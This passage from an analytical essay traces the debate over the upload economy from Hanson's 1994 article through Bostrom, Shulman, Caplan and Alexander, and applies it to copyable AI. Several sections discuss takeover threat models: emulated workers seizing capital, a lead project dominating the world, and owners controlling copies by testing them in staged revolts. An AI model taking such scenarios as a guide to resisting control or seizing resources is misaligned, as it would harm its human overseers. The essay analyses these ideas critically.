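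Brown objected that slavery is rarely profitable, because owners must spend so much to prevent revolt. Hanson said that he had neither advocated nor assumed slavery, and that a vastly larger supply of labour would lower wages under many arrangements. He was right about wages, but ownership changes which values spread. In the 1994 version, a person who dislikes the idea of copies doesn't make any. A company that owned that person's scan could copy them anyway. Selection would favour whatever made an upload profitable to its owner, and the upload's wish to multiply would hardly matter.

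Companies might also have trouble finding meek people among those willing to take a 10% chance. Emlyn had written "Exploit me, I don't care," but in the hope of becoming one of the first posthumans. Five days later, Emlyn predicted that copies of Emlyn in servitude would be "pretty cranky" and suggested how they might secretly contact each other.

### Piracy and torture

Thieves could copy people without their consent. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload could make millions more and force them to work in secret by torturing them, which would leave no direct physical evidence. He expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid as a result. Some might prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls that destroyed their contents if anybody broke in. Without strong cryptography, they might also hesitate to travel as data.

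These precautions suit an upload with few copies better than they suit the meek worker, whom a company hopes to install on billions of machines. Each machine would give thieves another chance to steal a copy, and a mind chosen for its obedience would be especially useful to them.

### Whether laws could change the selection

In his published 2006 debate with Hanson, Hughes called the selection argument "a radical Social Darwinism". He objected that such selection would eliminate uploads who wanted unions or minimum wages and leave only those willing to work for subsistence. Hanson answered that governments could prevent this only by severely limiting the number of copies of each upload.

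Hughes thought laws could instead change which traits were advantageous. He suggested a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that uploads must spend at least 30% of their processing time on unpaid personal enrichment. He feared that without such policies people could drift towards "hive-mind drone existences".

The 30% rule would stop an eager upload from beating its rivals by giving up all its free time. Lenders could still favour uploads who worked hardest in the other 70% or demanded least in return. Hanson's limit of 1,000 copies per person would do more to preserve variety, because filling a billion jobs would take at least a million different people.

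### Selling a mind in parts

Hanson assumed that customers would have to take the whole person. *The Upload Economy* (YakWaxx, 1997), written three years before the corporate thread, imagined a market in parts of minds. Everyone in it has a "cut-and-paste" mind and advertises it. Anyone who likes another person's sense of humour or grasp of quantum theory can copy it into a new individual or paste it into themselves. Since everyone can copy themselves, doing so gives no advantage, and the people who succeed are those whom others want to copy.

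Sandberg pointed out that Hanson treated uploads as indivisible, because a brain is a tangle of connections with no clear modules. He said his sense of humour emerged from his whole neural network and would be hard to copy separately. He expected this to hold at first, but thought things could get interesting once people learned to reverse-engineer their minds. YakWaxx agreed and planned to become modular as soon as possible, since "otherwise the AIs will have me for dinner".

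Sandberg also thought uploads would trade other things, such as virtual worlds, knowledge and access to the physical world. If he needed a skill, he might hire somebody who had it. YakWaxx preferred to copy whatever part of Sandberg's mind was "filed under 'tropical rain forest creation'". This would save Sandberg time and increase the amount of him in the world.

Copying his forest-making skill into a million other minds probably would not do Sandberg much good. YakWaxx had argued that people become safer as their minds spread, but copies of the skill would not preserve Sandberg's memories or pay for his hardware. In such a market, selection acts on the skill, and the person it came from may disappear.

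Minds might also combine. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a 2009 post to the list's successor, argues that copies of one person could link their minds more easily than strangers could. A method of sharing knowledge that worked for two copies would soon work for the whole family of copies, and its members could trust each other as they trust themselves. If linked minds worked more efficiently, they would outcompete individuals. Hanson, however, had written in 1994 that some copy families might fight constantly.

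### Moravec's diving suit

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) expected competition to work against human minds altogether. He imagined a distant future in which uploads and AIs live in a vast computer network and trade their work for memory and processing time. Those who can't earn enough shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

An upload is expensive to run because it needs a simulated body. Moravec wrote that people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, and concluded that a human mind needs at least the illusion of a body to stay sane. He estimated that a brain would fit in 10^15 bits but that its simulated body and surroundings would take a thousand times more. If memory were the main expense, nearly all of an upload's rent would pay for that simulation, though uploads could save money by sharing surroundings.

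The upload would also need everything translated into familiar objects, with other programs appearing as animals or demons, for example, and accounting entries as coins. An AI could work with the data directly. Moravec compared the human to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

Moravec thought a few people might make a living from human-flavoured art, but others would feel pressure to change. They would first substitute simpler programs for the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, keeping only the details they noticed. Then they might buy faster thinking procedures from the AIs, one at a time, until nothing recognisably human remained.

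In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that the brain is especially good at dealing with the physical world, and that much useful work would involve physical objects for a long time. This gave him a reason to expect human minds to last longer than they would in Moravec's network, where little such work is left. Moravec's network also contains AIs at least as clever as people, whereas Hanson's scenario assumes that nobody has built them yet.

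The two forecasts could come true one after the other, since Hanson expected competitive AI to end the upload era eventually, though he thought the era might seem long to the fast uploads living in it. Brown had suggested in December 1999 that different kinds of minds might win different jobs even before that era ended. Simple software would do the easiest work, cheap uploads would do some of the rest, and a mind that kept upgrading itself might handle thousands of jobs at once and grow richer.

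## How later writers used the upload economy

Nick Bostrom, who had argued about identity on the Extropians list, combined Moravec's worry about minds selling themselves off in pieces with Hanson's economics of copying. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004), he asked whether competition among uploads could destroy everything people value. He cited Hanson's 1994 article for the economics and two of Moravec's books for the future ecology of minds, and thanked Hanson for comments. He had circulated a draft in May 2001, so the essay comes almost directly out of the Extropian debates.

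### Bostrom's two bad futures

Bostrom kept Hanson's central claim that uploads could multiply faster than any economy can grow, which would push average income close to subsistence. He thought the number of uploads might double in days. Like Hanson, he used the Hutterites as an example. Hanson was willing to call a vast population of poor copies a good outcome if their lives were worth living, but Bostrom doubted that competition would leave them such lives.

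In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads learn to separate their minds into modules and connect them to other people's. An upload stops doing arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module. Later it rents a module to speak for it, and finally one to manage its life. More efficient rivals gradually displace the uploads who prefer to do these things themselves. The result might be a rich and very complicated society in which nothing is conscious. In a 1997 post to the list, YakWaxx had described a similar market in parts of minds as something to look forward to. Bostrom didn't cite that post, so the likeness may be a coincidence.

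In the second scenario, uploads are still conscious, but most of what makes consciousness worth having is gone. Uploads who spend no time on jokes, friendship or music outcompete those who do, until only drudgery is left.

Biologists explain some seemingly useless human activities as signals, like a peacock's tail, which shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that signaling would keep uploads writing poetry. Much animal display serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need in order to reproduce. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly doesn't need to judge it by its displays. And many signals of this kind, such as gang violence, have no value in themselves.

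Bostrom presented both scenarios as possibilities. The module scenario might fail because a mathematics module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case whole minds would survive. Sandberg had suspected this kind of dependence when he told YakWaxx that his sense of humour came from his whole brain. Bostrom accepted the possibility but saw no strong reason to count on it.

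He also assumed that at least some people would give up leisure to multiply. In an October 2004 discussion of the essay on the SL4 mailing list, Sebastian Hagen wrote that becoming an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. Michael Wilson quoted this with alarm and argued that minds with subjective experience would always be less efficient than minds without it. Another member, Jeff Medina, saw no advantage in removing subjective experience. Neither had any evidence from comparing the two kinds of mind.

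### Why Bostrom wanted a single authority

If competition would lead to one of these futures, people could try to stop the dangerous minds from arising. Bostrom thought this hopeless, because some people alive today would already count as such minds. He preferred to change what competition rewards. Governments could tax outsourcing and subsidise "eudaemonic" minds, his term for those that keep their human interests.

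Bostrom gave reasons why people who value leisure might not be able to simply live on their investments, even though Hanson's reluctant copiers end up as a tiny but rich minority. More productive drudges might eventually rob them or rewrite the laws. Their own values might also drift, and each person who wanted leisure-loving minds to survive would be tempted to leave the expense to others. Even if they kept all their property, he would have considered the outcome a disaster, because the drudges would have taken almost everything else in the universe.

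A tax of this kind slows the country that imposes it. If two economies start out the same size, and one grows at 20% a year while the other grows at 18% because it protects leisure, the second will be less than a fifth the size of the first after a century. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself.

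Hughes reached a similar conclusion in 2006, when he agreed that a minimum wage for uploads would need global governance. In both cases, one country that opts out can undercut the rest. Bostrom's argument is sound if the productive minds are the joyless ones and small differences in growth keep accumulating. He did not predict that either condition would hold. He also warned that a singleton might become an oppressive regime that had no outside rivals and never ended.

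### Hanson and Shulman on emulation in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts from Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument in late 2008. The essays on emulation were mostly an exchange between Hanson and Carl Shulman, who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford. The two men discussed whether the first group to make a working emulation could take over the world.

Hanson expected the first group to make an emulation to be little more than a year ahead of its rivals. He thought that nobody would fund an attempt with a 1% chance of success while it cost a trillion dollars, but that dozens of groups would try once it cost less than a billion. He also couldn't imagine many different ways to make an emulation, and he thought news of the first success would attract enormous investment. The leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the industrial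 revolution, but no more. This argument adds an account of the race to enter the competitive market he described in his 1994 article.

Shulman thought that one year could be enough. As soon as an emulation costs less to run than an engineer's salary, the project should copy its own best engineers and set them to work on improving emulation. He wrote the process as an equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here *s* is the project's knowledge, measured in years of research already done, *h* is its computer hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. More knowledge reduces the hardware each emulation needs, so *e* rises with *s*, and the additional researchers then add to knowledge faster. Shulman concluded that if knowledge was doubling steadily, ten times as much hardware would produce an immediate explosion. A government could supply that hardware by handing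 over the country's server farms.

The equation supports less than this. Suppose *e* grows in proportion to *s* raised to some power *p*. If *p* is 1, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If *p* is one half, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If *p* is 2, each takes half as long as the one before. More hardware shortens all the intervals but doesn't change the pattern. A server farm would greatly speed up a project, but whether its progress ran away would depend on *p*, which nobody could measure because the technology didn't exist.

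Hanson objected that the project's emulated engineers would not be free, because the project would give up the rent it could have earned on each one it kept in the laboratory. Anyone else with money could also pay for research. Shulman replied that renting them out risked letting rivals copy the design. As long as the project kept its secret, a dollar spent on research would buy far more there than anywhere else. This is a fair answer, but it depends on how long the project could keep the design secret.

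### Evicting the Alices

Shulman's other essay cited and built on Hanson's 1994 article, and looked at what happens when a copy's skills go out of date. In its example, a server farm runs millions of copies of Alice, a programmer who knows one programming language. A better language appears, and copies of Bob, who has learned it, offer to work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware. They are all about to be switched off at once, and most other workers know that the same will eventually happen to them.

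Shulman asked why the emulated workers in Hanson's market would not resist. They would be numerous, clever and close to each other, and they may have friends in the army. He thought they would be more likely to seize the capital they needed, so the owners, including ordinary humans, could keep their wealth only if they could reliably control the workers. But anyone with that much control could also use it to build an obedient workforce and take over the world, which would end Hanson's peaceful market.

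Hanson answered that people in poor societies had often accepted killing, starvation and enormous inequality without living under totalitarian rule. He also listed precautions owners could take, such as putting tracking devices in the hardware, introducing new models gradually so that no large group became obsolete at once, and training the same person for several trades so that some copies would always survive. They could test candidates in simulated revolts and choose those who didn't join in. The owner who shuts down copies of Alice could even be another copy of Alice. If workers insisted, owners might promise them an endless retirement at very low speed.

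Shulman took the list as support for his case, since these were all methods of control. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that this hasn't produced a world dictatorship. He was right that ordinary contract enforcement doesn't lead to world domination, but testing copies of a mind in staged revolts is a much stronger tool than a job reference. Shulman asked what chance Hanson gave a secret government project with a six-month lead and access to such methods. Hanson called the fear paranoid and didn't give a number.

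### Families that sacrifice their members

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) developed the idea that the Alices might not mind. It cited Hanson's 1994 article twice, for falling wages and for the view that losing a copy made the night before is like forgetting a party. Hanson had expected selection to favour people who were comfortable with being copied. Shulman expected it to go further and favour "superorganisms", families of copies whose members would die for the family's goals.

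Such a family could do things that other workers would resist. It could save a member when it was most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy before it got tired. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The family could also try a new way of teaching on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the rest. And it could limit its own numbers to keep its price high, without asking a court to stop pirate copying.

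Members wouldn't have to believe that a copy is the same person. A soldier might accept death for her country a hundred million times if another copy could always carry on her life. Shulman also argued that someone who cares only about her own future selves has a selfish reason to train her copies to be unselfish. If A will become B and C and cares equally about both, she will want B and C to care about each other.

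In war, such a family might accept losses that human beings would not. Shulman imagined a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. A superorganism could rebuild from saved copies of its members, and if its numbers doubled every week, it would recover in less than a month. Bostrom had been looking for ways to create a singleton, and Shulman thought superorganisms would make one easier to build. Teams from each ruling family could inspect the others for broken treaties and then return to their saved states, so that they couldn't take secrets home. These methods could support either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

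Someone who linked to the paper in a forum post was "mystified" that Hanson's posts on upload economics never mentioned it. Hanson eventually responded in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that resetting workers every hour would throw away what they learned. Copies that stay in different jobs develop different skills, and if they can't be merged again, a family that keeps only one version will lose to families that let their members specialise. He also thought contracts could deliver most of the same gains. A person could agree before being copied that each copy would end when it could no longer cover its own costs.

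The point about learning is strong for long projects but weak for the short tasks Shulman had in mind. The point about contracts does not change the case of the Alices, because an agreement to die is hard to enforce against millions of people who have changed their minds. Hanson conceded that copies with the same training would cooperate more easily, but he saw no reason for that cooperation to spread to a whole civilisation.

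### The multipolar chapter of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom combined these ideas in a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios, in which many competing agents hold power and none controls the outcome. The chapter opens with "Of horses and men", the section covered by the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17*. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but cars and tractors replaced them. Hanson had used the same distinction between machines that help workers and machines that replace them. People have an advantage over horses because they can own the machines that replace them.

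Bostrom then returned to copies that work briefly and die casually, and to the unconscious outsourcers of his 2004 essay. His main addition was the idea of a second transition. Even if a crowded, competitive world of emulations came first, its fast-thinking inhabitants might soon build AI from scratch, and one group might take control at that stage. So for Bostrom, a peaceful start would not settle who ruled in the end. Hanson also expected AI to end the upload era.

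### What *The Age of Em* added

Hanson himself extended the 1994 article in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He kept the main assumptions that emulations, or ems, arrive before other human-level AI, that nobody can take a mind apart and rearrange it, and that wages fall to near the cost of hardware. He then tried to describe daily life in such a world. He had previewed much of this in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012).

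In 1994 Hanson had considered speed mainly in relation to body size and interest rates, but he later used it to redesign the firm. If every manager has four subordinates, a company with five levels has 341 people, and the top three levels contain 21 managers who spend much of their time in meetings. One em running 21 times as fast could do all 21 jobs, with no need for meetings among them.

Speed would also determine where ems lived. Signals between computers can't travel faster than light, and the faster a mind runs, the longer any delay seems to it. Hanson estimated that ems running 16 times as fast as humans could hold a natural conversation across about 1,000 kilometres, and those running 256 times as fast across about 60. He therefore expected ems to crowd into a few huge cities, with the fastest and most powerful in the centre.

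Hanson also described a plumber who wakes up, splits into a thousand copies, and sends each one out on a two-hour job. All but one then end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off and repeats this the next morning. He remembers a life of two-hour working days, yet he and his copies spend about 99% of their combined hours plumbing. Whether this is one pleasant life or a thousand short, hard ones depends on the old dispute about copies, but the economic argument requires only that enough plumbers think it is pleasant.

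Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described more of the book's details in *Book Review*. Hanson used studies of fatigue to predict the length of an em's breaks. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so an em should rest for about a tenth of its working day. He based his growth estimate on the one to three months a modern factory takes to produce machines worth as much as its own. He thought an em economy might double every month, week or day, and that the whole era might last only a year or two in human time. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions held, and in at least 10% regardless.

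### Caplan's and Alexander's criticisms

Bryan Caplan agreed with much of the economics. After a conversation with Hanson, he summed up their shared view on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon expected growing populations to get richer. In their view, humans would live well off their property, while machines would earn only enough to cover their upkeep.

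When the book came out, Caplan questioned whether humans would be allowed to keep that property. Hanson had already argued in the 2012 talk that although retired people produce nothing and own a great deal, workers don't kill them and divide up their savings, because doing so would threaten the laws that protect everyone else. In the book he added that many ems would themselves be retired, running slowly on their savings, and would want the same protection as humans.

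Hanson's answer is better than an appeal to friendship between humans and ems, since it relies on some ems having a stake in the rules. But it depends on how many ems have that stake. Most workers today expect to retire on a pension, whereas Shulman's Alices expect to be switched off. Shulman had also pointed out in 2008 that many modern genocides targeted minorities who were richer than their neighbours.

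Another objection was that poverty might hardly matter to a mind that lives in software. A post on Econlib (2009) asked why everyone couldn't be emperor of a simulated world, even if physical resources were scarce. Hanson agreed that most ems would enjoy comfortable virtual surroundings. But several readers of the post pointed out that running a mind and simulating its palace both take computing power. An em at subsistence could also work in pleasant surroundings and have no spare time to enjoy them.

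Alexander admired the book but doubted that ems would come before AI. Hanson had set aside large surveys of AI researchers in favour of his own informal conversations, yet for emulation he relied on a few enthusiasts who were not brain-scanning experts. Alexander considered this a double standard. He added that engineers had built cars without copying muscles and aeroplanes without copying birds, and he expected them to build minds without copying brains. AI has since stayed ahead of brain emulation, as he expected.

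Alexander's other main criticism was about what employers might do to an em's mind. Hanson expected modest adjustments, such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander thought an employer would immediately use permanent, targeted stimulants and a switch for the brain's reward system, so that the worker would never want to think about anything but the task. Hanson had argued that slavery would be rare because free workers are more productive and would accept subsistence wages anyway. That argument assumes that slaves resent their work, but an employer who controls the reward switch can remove the resentment.

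Alexander feared that such ems would be only a step away from an economy with no people in it, in which automated firms sell batteries and mining equipment to other automated firms for ever. The idea is close to Bostrom's society of unconscious outsourcers, although Alexander took it from the philosopher Nick Land. In his book, Hanson had already advised readers who disliked his future to look at it first from the point of view of a typical inhabitant, and to listen to what that person would criticise about our world. Alexander replied that the citizens of *Brave New World* were content too. Selection explains why ems would approve of their lives, so their approval is weak evidence that the lives are good.

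### Votes and resources for digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom asked what others would owe digital minds, rather than what copies would earn. Both had cited the 1994 article in earlier work, but they now wrote about digital minds in general, including those not scanned from a brain. They warned that such minds might have "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", partly because people could mass-produce them and the benefits to so many minds would add up.

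On Hanson's figures from 2000, a human costs $50,000 a year to support and an upload $500, so the same money supports one human or a hundred uploads. Anyone who counts human and upload welfare equally and wants to do the most good will choose the uploads. Finney came close to this problem when he asked what would happen if uploads shared equally in any redistribution. In 2004, Bostrom pointed out that a government that promised every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

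Voting raises the same difficulty. If an upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 weeks. If a democracy allowed free copying and gave each copy a vote, humans would lose their majority. Shulman had told Hanson in 2008 that democracies would have to either deny uploads the vote or hand over power to them.

Hanson suggested in his 2012 talk that all the copies of one person could act as a single political unit. Copying would then bring no extra votes, but each member of a family of a trillion copies would have almost no say in the laws it lived under. Officials would also have to decide when two copies had diverged enough to count as separate families. Corbin and Clark, who agreed about almost everything else, had disagreed about whether that takes seconds or decades.

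All of this assumes that the minds can be better or worse off. Caplan remarked in 2011 that a robot without mental states would no more consume its wages than his toaster eats bread. An upload that behaves like a person would at least have the same sort of claim to this as the person it came from, but the question is harder for a mind of a completely different design.

### Which steps work without uploads

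In the 2012 talk, Hanson sorted his conclusions by their assumptions. Some hold for any machine that can be made in a factory, do most human jobs, and have its training copied. Others hold only if the machine is a model of a human being. AI systems trained on human writing can also be copied, so this division is a good guide to how much of the 1994 argument applies to them.

| Step in the 1994 argument | Does it apply to copyable AI? |
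|---|---|
| Train one worker, then copy the result cheaply | Yes |
| Competition pushes pay towards the cost of hardware | Yes, for any job the AI can do as well as a person |
| Owners of capital gain as wages fall | Yes, if other capital remains scarce |
| A worker must agree to be copied | No, the developer decides |
| Most jobs fall to machines within a few years | Only if the AI's abilities are as broad and even as a person's |
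| Competition selects among human values | Only in a changed form |
| Copies respect property because they share human ties and habits | Not without further evidence |

Pascual Restrepo's 2025 result, which ties wages to the value of computing power, is close to the wage rule in Hanson's 1998 paper. Restrepo doesn't mention brain scanning because his result doesn't depend on it. Philip Trammell's figures on how few people own much capital don't depend on it either, so they apply to AI. These resemblances are not evidence that either economist drew on the Extropians, since anyone who adds labour-replacing machines to a standard growth model is likely to reach similar results.

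The argument is stronger for AI in one respect. The lawyer in Hanson's example stopped copying herself when she thought a copy's life would no longer be worth living, but a company that owns a trained model has no such reason to stop. It can run another copy whenever the copy earns more than its electricity and hardware cost, though a firm with few rivals could still charge much more than those costs.

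The speed of the change is less certain. Hanson's forecast of sudden job losses assumed that machines would be about as good as people at nearly everything. AI has developed unevenly and may be far better than people at one task while failing at another in the same job. The tasks left to people may then become more valuable, at least for a while.

The forecasts about values change most when applied to AI. Hanson expected lenders to search the human population for hard-working people who liked being copied. AI developers can train a system towards the behaviour they want and choose between versions, so competition acts on developers and their methods as well as on the minds. Shulman thought his own argument still held. In the abstract of a seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended it from emulations to intelligent software of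 any kind, and predicted groups of related programs that would sacrifice themselves for a common aim.

Copies of one AI start with the same training, and they need not fear death as humans do. Hanson's objection still applies, because copies that learn on different jobs may diverge. But his reasons for expecting peace are harder to apply to trained AIs. He relied on ems who remembered being human, fell in love, saved for retirement and worried about the law, whereas a trained AI may imitate all of this without having any savings to protect.
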